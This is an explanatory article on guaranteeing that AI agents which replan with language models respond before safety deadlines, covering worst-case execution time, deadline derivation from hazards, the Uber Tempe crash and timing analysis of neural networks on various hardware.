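# Guaranteeing timely safe responses from AI agents that replan under deadlines

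## Deadlines, running time and why learned agents are hard to bound

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce the right result by a deadline. Anti-lock brakes, flight controls and chemical plants depend on such systems, and engineers have spent about fifty years learning to prove that their software will finish in time before they go into service. An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. Many recent agents use a learned model, often a large language model, to choose some of those actions. When such an agent drives a car or moves a robot arm, it is also a real-time system, because the world keeps changing while the model computes. The established proofs start from a known upper limit on how long each piece of software can run, and a large language model has no useful limit.

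In a hypothetical case, a language model is planning the movements of a delivery robot travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second. While the model is working out how to get round a parked van, a person steps out three metres ahead. The robot will reach the person in two seconds, and it needs some of that time to brake. If the model takes six seconds to finish, its plan will come four seconds after the collision, however good the plan is. Six seconds is a short time for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

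### Fast enough, every time

A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful or safe. In their 1994 survey *Real-Time Computing*, Shin and Ramanathan sort deadlines by the consequences of missing them. A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic, as when anti-lock brakes react too late to a locked wheel. It is firm if a late result, such as a late video frame, is worthless but does no great harm. It is soft if a late result keeps some value that shrinks over time. The robot's deadline for stopping is hard, while its deadline for finding a slightly shorter route to the next customer is soft.

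Definitions of a hard deadline vary. Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990), in *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?*, call a deadline hard whenever a late result has no value, and reserve "critical" for tasks whose lateness could cause a catastrophe. They separate the two because designers who treat every strict deadline as critical end up with an overbuilt, inflexible system. Buttazzo (2011), in the textbook *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, calls a deadline hard when missing it could cause a catastrophe, a definition that suits a robot among pedestrians.

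Engineers use "real-time" to mean predictable, although in everyday speech it means quick. In *The Challenges of Real-Time AI*, Musliner, Hendler and colleagues (1994) give the example of a database that answers within a few seconds. People call it real-time, but it isn't in the technical sense if nobody can say beforehand whether it would respond in time when milliseconds matter. Buttazzo repeats the computer scientist John Stankovic's story about averages, in which a man drowns crossing a stream with an average depth of six inches.

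Shin and Ramanathan make the same point with a small scheduling problem. Six tasks, some of which need the results of others, run on two processors. One task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all six tasks by time 26 but misses the deadline at 16. Another takes until 31 and meets both deadlines. The quicker schedule would be better for most computing, but a real-time system cannot use it.

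### Four terms and a worked example

A task's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take on given hardware when nothing interrupts it. Its response time is the time from its release, when it becomes due to start, until it finishes, including any wait for other tasks. Jitter is the variation in timing from run to run, which for response times can be measured as the difference between the longest and the shortest. In preemption, the operating system suspends a running task to let a more urgent one use the processor, then resumes the suspended task.

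Suppose the robot has one processor and two tasks. A brake check takes 5 milliseconds (ms), is released every 50 ms and must finish within 20 ms of its release. A route update takes 30 ms and is released every 200 ms. For simplicity, assume both tasks always take their full WCET and switching between them takes no time.

Without preemption, the brake check may come due just after the route update has started. It then waits almost 30 ms, runs for 5 ms, and finishes almost 35 ms after its release, well past its deadline. When the processor is free, it responds in 5 ms, so its jitter is nearly 30 ms. With preemption and priority for the brake check, it responds in 5 ms every time. The route update now takes between 30 and 35 ms, a minor delay for a task that comes due every 200 ms. Preemption changes these response times without changing either task's WCET.

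Faster hardware is a poor substitute for preemption. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulates a language model with 8 billion parameters sharing an AI chip with a motor-control task. If the model's computation can't be interrupted, the motor task misses 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory alone reduces this only to 72%, because long stretches of the model's computation still occupy the chip when the motor task comes due. But preemption can also slow tasks down, because the interrupting task pushes the other task's data out of the cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor. Buttazzo cites measurements on one chip where this increased the worst-case execution time (WCET) by as much as 33%.

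### The classical recipe

Engineers traditionally guarantee deadlines by bounding the running time of every task, showing that all the tasks can meet their deadlines on the shared hardware, and specifying what happens if an assumption fails.

No algorithm can bound the running time of every program, because it would also have to determine whether each program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by limiting how many times each loop can repeat and by banning recursion (a routine that calls itself) or limiting its depth, as Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*. An analysis tool can then compute an upper bound from the code and a model of the processor. Wilhelm and colleagues distinguish this bound from the true WCET and from the longest observed time. For example, if the slowest measured run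 of the route update took 28 ms, the true WCET might be 30 ms and the computed bound 36 ms. Only the computed bound supports a guarantee. Measurement tends to underestimate the WCET because the worst input may never have occurred, but Wilhelm and colleagues found it to be the common method in most parts of industry.

Testing can miss such cases even in critical systems. Buttazzo recounts how a timing fault delayed the first space shuttle flight. Engineers had tested the control system intensively, but the fault depended on a brief overload at start-up that had a 1 in 67 chance of pushing one of the redundant processors out of sync.

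The second step, schedulability analysis, uses the bounds from the first to calculate whether every task meets its deadline when all of them compete for the same processor. For the third step, Stankovic and Ramamritham note that predictability always rests on assumptions, such as those about workloads and failures, that can turn out to be false. They propose an error handler, a simple alternative action that takes the system to a safe state. If the deadline is *D* and the handler needs at most *C*, the handler must start no later than *D* − *C*. For example, with a deadline of 100 ms and an emergency stop that needs 20 ms of computing, the stop routine takes over if the main task has not finished by 80 ms.

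Under this arrangement, only the stop routine needs a proven time bound. Later designs develop this idea into full fallback controllers. The arrangement works only where a safe alternative exists. For critical tasks, which must themselves finish by the deadline, Stankovic and Ramamritham still required guarantees at every layer, from the hardware up.

### What a replanning agent does in each cycle

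An agent that replans repeats a cycle. It reads its cameras and other sensors, runs its learned model to make a plan, checks the plan against its safety rules and the latest sensor readings, and then acts. It often starts planning again while still carrying out the previous plan.

Most software for training and testing language-model agents pauses the environment while the agent plans. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running. The agent has a fixed allowance for thinking at each step, and if it hasn't returned an action when the allowance runs out, the game applies a default. In two of the games, the default is to continue in the same direction, which would keep a delivery robot moving towards a pedestrian in its path.

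A language model plans by generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It appends each token to the text so far and uses the longer text to compute the next. Models trained to reason write long intermediate working before they answer, and every token of that working takes time. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token when they called DeepSeek's models over the internet, and total time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens. At that rate, a model can generate about 42 tokens, a sentence or two, in the robot's two seconds, while 8,000 tokens take more than six minutes. Faster chips reduce the time per token, but the number of tokens is usually unknown until the model stops.

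### Three sources of variation

The most obvious source of variation is the length of the computation. Musliner and colleagues describe the same problem in older AI planners, which may find a plan at once or backtrack through an enormous number of possibilities. Capping the output helps, but it does not ensure that every answer arrives on time. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) limited a language model to 30 tokens per answer and used it to advise a simulated driver. They ran each of three model sizes 300 times and took the longest time as the deadline, which was 186 ms for the smallest model, 250 ms for the middle one and 613 ms for the largest. In the driving simulation, the models still missed some deadlines. Prahlad and colleagues call the misses relatively rare and attribute them to overhead from the surrounding program, to requests that arrived every 100 ms, and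 to inference that took longer when the driver's behaviour was changing. The trial runs had not reproduced those conditions, so the longest time observed in them was not an upper bound on the running time in the simulation.

Running time also depends on the hardware and whatever else shares it. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a processor on which finding an instruction in the cache, normally the quicker case, could make the whole task slower, because the processor then ran ahead on a wrong guess and had to undo the work. Sharing hardware makes timing even harder to predict. In *EdgePace*, Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a task that processed images from four cameras on a small robotics computer. A heavy computing load on the graphics processor barely affected the task, but a load that kept the shared memory busy made it miss about 73% of its deadlines. A small language model with 1.5 billion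 parameters made it miss 18%. The model and the camera task used separate processing units, and the delay came from the memory they shared. So a language model's running time is hard to bound, and the model can also disrupt the timing of simpler, otherwise predictable tasks.

When the model runs in a data centre, response time depends partly on the network. The request has to travel there and may wait behind other users' requests, and the answer has to travel back over a radio link that may fade or drop. If the connection fails, the answer may never come, and no analysis of the robot's own software can rule that out. Running the model on board removes the round trip but introduces the contention that Mei and colleagues measured.

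### Late, wrong and stale

Buttazzo remarks that in critical applications a result after the deadline is "not only late but wrong". Late answers and wrong answers may have the same consequences, but they need different remedies. Prahlad and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a driving coach correctly tells the driver to turn right, but five seconds after the car has passed the junction. In the second, it promptly sends the driver into the wrong lane. The smallest of their three models was the quickest, but with its advice the simulated car failed to stop at the stop sign.

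Computing an answer faster helps little if the answer is wrong, as an accident in Tallinn shows. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light and collided with a city bus, whose driver had braked sharply. Wilkins (2026) reported the collision in the press article *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the operator blamed a misread signal, citing night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the lights.

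A plan is stale when the agent computed it from observations that no longer match the world. In one of the games Wen and colleagues used, the agent steers a snake around obstacles. An agent that planned at length correctly foresaw a trap, but it crashed the snake into a wall by following a plan based on an old position. Across the three games, this kind of agent scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000.

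Training can reduce the problem. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained in an environment that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. They trained another agent in an environment that kept changing while it reasoned, and gave it new observations before it had finished. When its allowance per step shrank from 400 tokens to 50, this agent lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on an unfamiliar one. This training greatly improved average performance, but it does not limit how late any single answer can be.

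Lateness is also usually measured from the task's release, whereas a plan's staleness is measured from when the sensors take their readings. Mei and colleagues therefore set two requirements. The system must process each camera image within about 33 ms, and it must deliver the language model's answer while the scene it describes is still relevant, which is a matter of seconds. Meeting one requirement can cause the system to miss the other. When they scheduled work in order of arrival, the camera task missed only 3.6% of its deadlines, but the language model slowed to 1.6 tokens per second and all its answers expired before delivery.

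How much delay an agent can tolerate depends on how quickly its surroundings change. In the robot simulations in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, task completion stayed near 88% up to five times the baseline delay, then fell to 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty. A clock is enough to detect a late answer, and timestamping the observations helps detect one based on outdated observations, but a wrong answer can pass both checks.

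### Bounds that exist and do not help

A designer can always bound a language model's running time by cutting it off after a set number of tokens. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, a cap of 8,000 tokens limits generation to a little over six minutes, which is too long for a robot that must respond within two seconds. Stankovic and Ramamritham warned in 1990 that a bound can be valid and still too large to be of practical value. A cap of 40 tokens fits the two seconds but may stop the model before it finishes reasoning. When Wen and colleagues cut a reasoning model off at its limit, it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for a model that answers without long reasoning.

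Musliner and colleagues found the same problem with the planners of the time. If a system reserves the full worst-case time for an AI task, either the tasks do not fit on the hardware or the processor sits idle most of the time. They described three approaches. The first is to make the AI meet deadlines like any other task, which means simplifying it or making it interruptible. The second is to build quick reflexes into the AI system, though these may then depend on the unpredictable part to trigger them. The third is to run two subsystems side by side, so that a predictable one keeps the machine safe while the AI takes whatever time it needs. They called this third approach being "intelligent about real-time", as opposed to "intelligent in real-time".

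The side-by-side design looks the most promising for an agent built on a large language model, since it needs no bound on the model's running time. But the AI must not be able to disturb the predictable part that guarantees safety, and the camera experiment of Mei and colleagues shows that separate processing units do not ensure this. The predictable part must also take over while there is still time to act, and have a safe action available from whatever state the agent has left the machine in. Whether anyone can guarantee safety when the planner's running time cannot be usefully bounded depends on whether designers can meet these conditions.

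## Working out the deadline from the hazard

A safety deadline has to come from the hazard: how far away it is, how quickly the gap is closing and how long the machine needs to stop. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a method for choosing a learned model to run on a given robot, therefore sets the deadline from the robot's controller before anyone measures how fast the candidate models are. Prahlad and colleagues instead set the deadline for their driving coach at the longest time the language model had taken in 300 trial runs. A slower model would have produced a longer deadline, and the deadline would have been the same for a car going twice as fast.

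### The last moment to act

The designer picks a safe action, such as braking to a stop, and finds the last moment at which it still prevents harm. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (2026), in which a controller drives a cart towards a hazard, defines this moment as the last step at which maximum braking still avoids failure. The general version is the recoverable set, the states from which a fallback controller can still keep the system safe. The designer then subtracts the time that sensing, perception, communication and the actuators need, which gives the time left for planning.

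A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a stationary obstacle comes into view 50 metres ahead. The car can brake at 7 m/s².

- Braking distance: *v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 m
- Distance left before braking must start: 50 − 28.6 = 21.4 m
- Time left at 20 m/s: 21.4 / 20 = 1.07 s

The chain from camera to brakes has to fit into 1.07 seconds. If the sensors take 100 ms, perception 150 ms and the brakes 300 ms to build up force, about 520 ms remain for planning. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, a language model generates 11 tokens in that time.

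The planning budget is very sensitive to speed and braking. At 22 m/s, only 10% faster, the braking distance grows to 34.6 metres and the budget shrinks from 520 ms to about 150 ms. Just below 23 m/s it disappears. It also disappears at the original speed if a wet road reduces braking to 5 m/s², because the car then needs 40 metres to stop, which leaves half a second for everything else. So the designer has to calculate the budget from the car's highest permitted speed and the weakest braking it may face.

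It is easy to leave delays off the list. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, include the time that data spends waiting in queues and crossing a network, and require the probability that the total exceeds the physical deadline to stay below a stated limit. Timers also add delay. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a configuration of the open-source driving software Autoware in which one timer triggers perception every 100 ms and another triggers control every 30 ms. Data that arrives just after a tick waits for the next one, so these two timers can add up to 130 ms, a quarter of the planning budget in the example, even if the software takes no time to run. Because each component can meet its own deadline while the car still reacts too late, Yano and Azumi treat timing as a property of the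 whole path from sensor to actuator.

Sometimes the machine itself takes up most of the response time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds up the delays for a robot that must stop when a person breaks a light curtain, a row of beams guarding its workspace. The worst case is about 1.1 seconds, and the largest part of it is the mechanical stop, so a faster computer would help little. The stop signal travels over a wireless link, so a watchdog timer halts the robot if no messages arrive for a set time. The watchdog keeps a network delay from postponing the stop indefinitely, but it also causes some unnecessary stops.

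The designers convert the 1.1 seconds into a distance between the light curtain and the robot. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres in that time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that if a learned model is part of such a chain, its inference time adds to the safety distance. A slower model therefore needs more floor space.

The same method works for hazards that don't involve stopping distance. Gao and colleagues mention a robot arm that must correct its contact with an object before the force exceeds a tolerance. Suppose the arm presses at 0.1 m/s against a surface that pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression. The force rises by 1,000 newtons per second, so a limit of 50 newtons leaves 50 ms for the entire response.

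### How following distance grows with response time

Most of the obstacles a car meets are moving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), gives the minimum distance at which one car may follow another. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car meanwhile accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time, and only then brakes until it stops. The minimum distance *d* that still avoids a collision is

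*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car
- *ρ* (rho) is the rear car's response time
- *a* is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- *b* is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards
- *B* is the greatest braking of which the front car is capable

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The rear car travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² before it reacts. By then its speed is *v* + *aρ*, and it needs another (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* to stop. The front car's own stopping distance, *u*² / 2*B*, is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

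The model assumes that the rear car accelerates towards the car in front until it reacts. The rear car could be doing anything during that time, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, identifies full acceleration as the worst possibility. A real car could not follow a rule that allowed no response time.

For two cars at 20 m/s, with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 7 m/s² and *B* = 9 m/s², the formula gives these distances:

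| Response time | Minimum following distance |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 19.5 m |
| 1 s | 33.3 m |
| 2 s | 62.9 m |
| 6 s | 206.9 m |

Each second of delay adds about 26 metres to the distance the car must keep, plus a smaller amount that grows with the square of the delay. With a delay of six seconds, the time the language model needed in the delivery-robot example, the car would have to stay more than 200 metres back.

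The formula can give too short a distance in mixed traffic. Its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, in which case the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) shows that if the rear car has better brakes and is still the faster of the two when its response time ends, the cars are closest partway through braking. Suppose a car that brakes at 9 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s², both at 20 m/s, and the car takes one second to respond, without accelerating during that time. The formula gives 2.2 metres, but the gap closes by 5.6 metres before the car slows to the lorry's speed. A car that kept the calculated distance would hit the lorry, so this case needs a correction term.

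RSS also accommodates slow planners, because its deadline applies to the software that checks the distance and triggers the braking, not to the planner, as in the side-by-side design that Musliner and colleagues described. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, describes the model as an envelope. While the distance is safe, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the car must begin a prescribed response within *ρ*. The guarantee requires *ρ* to be a true upper limit. If the average response takes half a second but one in a thousand takes two seconds, the car needs 63 metres, not 20.

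### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car makers already derive deadlines from hazards when they plan for broken components. ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning safety when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval, so detection time plus reaction time must be less than the interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

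Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how quickly steering must be restored when a car's automatic steering fails in a bend. The forces on the tyres return the wheels to the centre, and the car runs straight on until it crosses the lane marking. At 100 km/h on a bend with a radius of 380 metres, this takes 0.99 seconds. The car needs about half a second to settle once steering returns, which leaves 490 ms to restore it. At 50 km/h on a tight urban expressway bend with a radius of 88 metres, the car leaves its lane after 0.74 seconds. That leaves 240 ms, which Kaihara and colleagues adopted as a design target. A deadline based on the higher speed would have been twice as long. Their backup controller ran continuously in step with the main one, and could detect a failure and take over within 10 ms.

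Leaving a lane is a measurable event, but many hazards have no such clear beginning. Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but Jones and colleagues report that engineers still rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors, with a threshold for each type of hazard. The interval is then the shortest time, across tests and simulations, between the fault and the score reaching the threshold. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the choice is written down and applied consistently.

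For an agent that replans, the more serious limit is the standard's scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A planner that misses a specified deadline is malfunctioning, but if the specification itself includes the delay, the car can react too late even though every component works as intended. That late reaction is a failure of what *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calls nominal safety, which means that the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software are free of errors. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how much time a design can lose this way.

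### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

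| Time before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 s | The classification changes to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The classification changes to bicycle |
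| 1.5 s | The classification changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | The classification changes to bicycle, now fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

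The software predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions. Whenever the object's classification changed, the software discarded those positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or, if the classification lasted long enough, moving along the next lane. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

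The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which an idealised calculation shows was too late to stop the car in time. The software limited its own braking to 7 m/s², so at 20 m/s the car would have needed 28.6 metres to stop. It covered that distance in 1.43 seconds, so braking had to begin about 1.4 seconds before impact.

That calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, but the design also limited jerk, the rate at which braking may increase, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car needs about 42 metres to stop. Braking therefore had to start no later than about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that time, the software still classified the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling in the next lane.

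By this calculation, the one-second suppression, the best-known detail of the crash, did less harm than the discarded history. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its jerk limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with the recorded 39 mph. With the full 7 m/s² immediately, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph, which might have greatly changed the outcome for her. To avoid the collision by braking alone, the software needed to recognise her path about a second earlier, when it had already been detecting her for 3.5 seconds.

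Uber told investigators that it used the suppression because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. Pausing to confirm a hazard is reasonable when there is time for it, but the design defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required more braking or more jerk than the limits allowed. The pause could therefore begin only after it was too late for permitted braking to prevent the collision. From then on, the design relied on the human operator to take the safe action, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

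The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. The driving system lost time because of how it was designed, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

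According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the suppression, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. By the same idealised arithmetic, the higher jerk limit alone would allow braking to start as late as 1.6 seconds before impact, instead of 2.1. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied. The result does not show how much each change contributed, because the new software contained other changes too.

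### Deadlines that change with the situation

A fixed deadline must be short enough for the worst situation the agent may meet, so it leaves available time unused in all the others. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) instead uses RSS in reverse, calculating how long the car's computer may take from the current distance to an obstacle. With the numbers used for the table of following distances, a 40-metre gap allows a response time of 1.2 seconds and a 20-metre gap allows 0.5 seconds. This makes the deadline depend on perception, so if the software overestimates the gap, the deadline will be too long.

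A changing deadline is not always worth the added complexity. In the cart experiment in *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks*, where every run started from the same state, deadlines computed from the predicted motion fell on the same steps as checks at a fixed interval. A changing deadline would only have an advantage in a more complicated setting, for example one with several hazards.

The agent can also change the deadline by changing its own behaviour. For the car that sees 50 metres ahead, a planner that takes six seconds is far too slow at 20 m/s but just meets the deadline at 7 m/s (about 25 km/h), with the same delays for sensing, perception and brakes. Slowing down is often the easiest way to give a large model more time, though it creates another hazard on a fast road.

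The deadline also depends on what the machine does while it waits. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* distinguishes two arrangements. If the controller repeats its last command whenever a new one is late, errors build up unchecked, and the model has to answer within a single control step. If the controller can follow a buffered plan and correct its course with fresh measurements, the model has until the next plan is due.

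All these calculations need a hazard with a known distance, force or speed. An agent that manages a power grid has no single quantity of that kind. After a line fails, the agent has to reroute power because the neighbouring lines carry more current, heat up and sag. Protective relays may then disconnect them, which puts more load on the remaining lines. How long this takes depends on the weather, demand and which line disconnects next. The designer can simulate many failures and use the shortest time to a second disconnection, but this misses failures that nobody thought to simulate. Relay settings give firmer numbers. If a relay disconnects an overloaded line after 20 seconds, the agent has to relieve the line within that time, and the designer can subtract the delays for measurement, communication and switching as before.

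Developers might skip this calculation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that delay is a matter of service quality in most screen-based services. An agent that reads and writes text in a control room looks much like such a service, so its developers could easily set the deadline by how long an operator is willing to wait. To base the deadline on the hazard instead, they must first decide when the hazardous event begins, as Jones and colleagues found with cars. It could begin with the first overloaded line, the first disconnection or the first customer without power, and each choice gives a different deadline.

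## Bounding how long a neural network takes

A fixed feed-forward network passes every input through the same layers in the same order, so it does nearly the same arithmetic each time. An image network multiplies the same number of values whether the camera shows an empty road or a crowd. Engineers therefore know how much computation it will need before it starts, unlike with a search-based planner or a language model that reasons at length. Most of the remaining variation in running time comes from clock speeds, cache contents and other work on the same chip.

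The time taken by the steps around the network can still depend on the input. For example, an object detector usually has to merge overlapping detections, and a crowd produces more of them. A language model runs a network of nearly fixed size once per token, so the methods below can bound the time for one token but not the number of tokens.

Engineers can bound a network's running time by analysing the program and the processor, by measuring many runs and adding a margin, or by fitting a statistical model to the measured times.

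### Analysing the program and the processor

Static analysis bounds a program's running time without executing the program. According to *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019), a tool first works out which paths through the code are possible and how often each loop can repeat. It then uses a model of the processor to calculate the longest time each stretch of code can take, and finally looks for the slowest path.

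The search for the slowest path is an optimisation problem. If stretch *i* of the code takes at most *c*ᵢ cycles and runs *n*ᵢ times, the bound is the largest possible value of

*n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + *n*₃*c*₃ + …

over all the counts that the program's branches and loop limits allow. This standard method saves the tool from listing every path, as Reymond, Amalou and Puaut (2024), in *WORTEX*, explain. For a network whose code never branches on the input, only one set of counts is possible. If a layer needs 200 cycles to set up and then repeats a loop 1,000 times at no more than 12 cycles each, it takes at most 12,200 cycles. The hard part is justifying the 12.

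When the tool cannot determine something about the hardware, it assumes the worst case, which keeps the bound valid but makes it longer. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues analysed a network of about 3 million parameters that removes background noise in headsets and hearing aids. They ran it on Patmos, a processor designed to make timing analysis easy. At 80 MHz, one run took 0.36 seconds and the static bound was 0.80 seconds, 2.25 times as long. Data reads account for more than half of the bound. The tool could not determine which addresses the program would read, so it counted all 1.7 million reads as cache misses.

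This bound may also be too long for the job. Cerioli and colleagues say the analysis guarantees that the network meets its deadline, but they don't say what the deadline is. The network processes sound in short overlapping frames, and at 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech, a new frame would arrive about every 16 ms. Even the measured time would be more than twenty times that interval, so a product would need a much faster processor or a smaller network.

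### Why GPUs resist static analysis

Larger networks usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation* (Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange, 2025) describes static timing guarantees for GPU software as "currently an open problem with no general acceptable solution". One obstacle is that manufacturers do not publish enough about how their chips work for anyone to build a reliable model. *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also calls predictable inference a major challenge and notes that the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing methods.

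Jeanmougin and colleagues solve one part of the problem. A GPU program runs as many threads, which execute the same code on different data. The GPU groups threads into warps, usually of 32, and all the threads in a warp carry out each instruction together. Several warps form a block and share one of the GPU's processing cores. While one warp waits for a result, another can use the core.

The method divides each warp's run into execution phases, in which the warp is starting instructions, and idle phases, in which it is only waiting for results. At worst, a warp is held up by every execution phase of every other warp in the block. If *E* is a warp's total execution time and *I* its total idle time, the bound for the whole block is therefore

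the sum of *E* over all warps + the largest *I* of any warp

In the paper's worked example, a warp executes for 9 cycles and idles for 5, so it takes 14 cycles when run alone. Two such warps take at most 9 + 9 + 5 = 23 cycles.

Simulating the block with every phase at its longest can underestimate the block's worst-case time. A phase that ends early can change which warp goes next, and the new order can make the whole block finish later. Jeanmougin and colleagues give an example with three warps in which shortening two phases lengthens the schedule. Their formula avoids this problem because it holds for any order, provided the core never sits idle while a warp is ready.

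They tested the formula on 583 simulated runs of GPU programs. With a realistic memory delay, the bound exceeded the simulated time by 12% or 15% on average, depending on how the core chose between warps, and by about 40% at worst. For an optimised matrix multiplication, the main operation in most neural networks, it exceeded the simulated time by 8.5% with 32 warps.

These figures depend on several simplifications. Jeanmougin and colleagues took each program's path from a simulated run instead of analysing every possible path. This matters little for neural networks, because programmers often write optimised GPU code with a single path. The researchers also left out the data cache, and doing so slowed the simulated GPU by about 9% on average.

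The analysis also assumes that memory requests never delay one another, which is a much more serious problem. Jeanmougin and colleagues say this is unlikely to be true in practice, and changing the simulator to make the same assumption made the programs run 2.3 times faster on average. A bound calculated this way could be well below the time a real GPU takes, because competition for memory can be as severe as in Mei and colleagues' camera experiment. The bound also covers only one block on one core, while a large network uses many blocks on many cores.

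### Hardware built to be predictable

Another solution is to choose hardware with fewer sources of timing variation. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one particular computation. If the circuit has its own memory and does nothing else, it can take the same number of clock cycles every time. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of FPGAs that evaluate small networks within microseconds, including one that forecasts instabilities in a fusion experiment from measurements taken a million times a second.

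Chen and colleagues also explain why fusion researchers do not use FPGAs for everything. The chips are difficult to program, and each design suits only particular inputs and algorithms. Researchers keep changing their models, so a new circuit for every version is hard to justify.

Size is the main obstacle to using predictable hardware for a language model. The Patmos bound comes to about 21 cycles per parameter. If the bound grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be more than six minutes per token for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model also would not fit in the board's 128 megabytes of memory. A faster predictable chip would shorten the bound, but even this small language model is 500 times as large as the network in the Patmos experiment.

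### Measuring and adding a margin

For most hardware, engineers run the program many times, take the longest time they observe and add a margin. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean give 20% as an example. They say the margin comes from industrial practice and engineering judgement, and that nothing guarantees the result is an upper bound. With a fixed network, the tests are unlikely to have missed the slowest input, so whether the bound holds depends mostly on whether the tests covered the hardware states the agent will meet.

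Hybrid methods measure short stretches of code and use static analysis to combine the results. They don't need a test that follows the slowest path, but the time for each stretch can still depend on what ran before it. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean conclude that current hybrid methods cannot in general guarantee an upper bound either.

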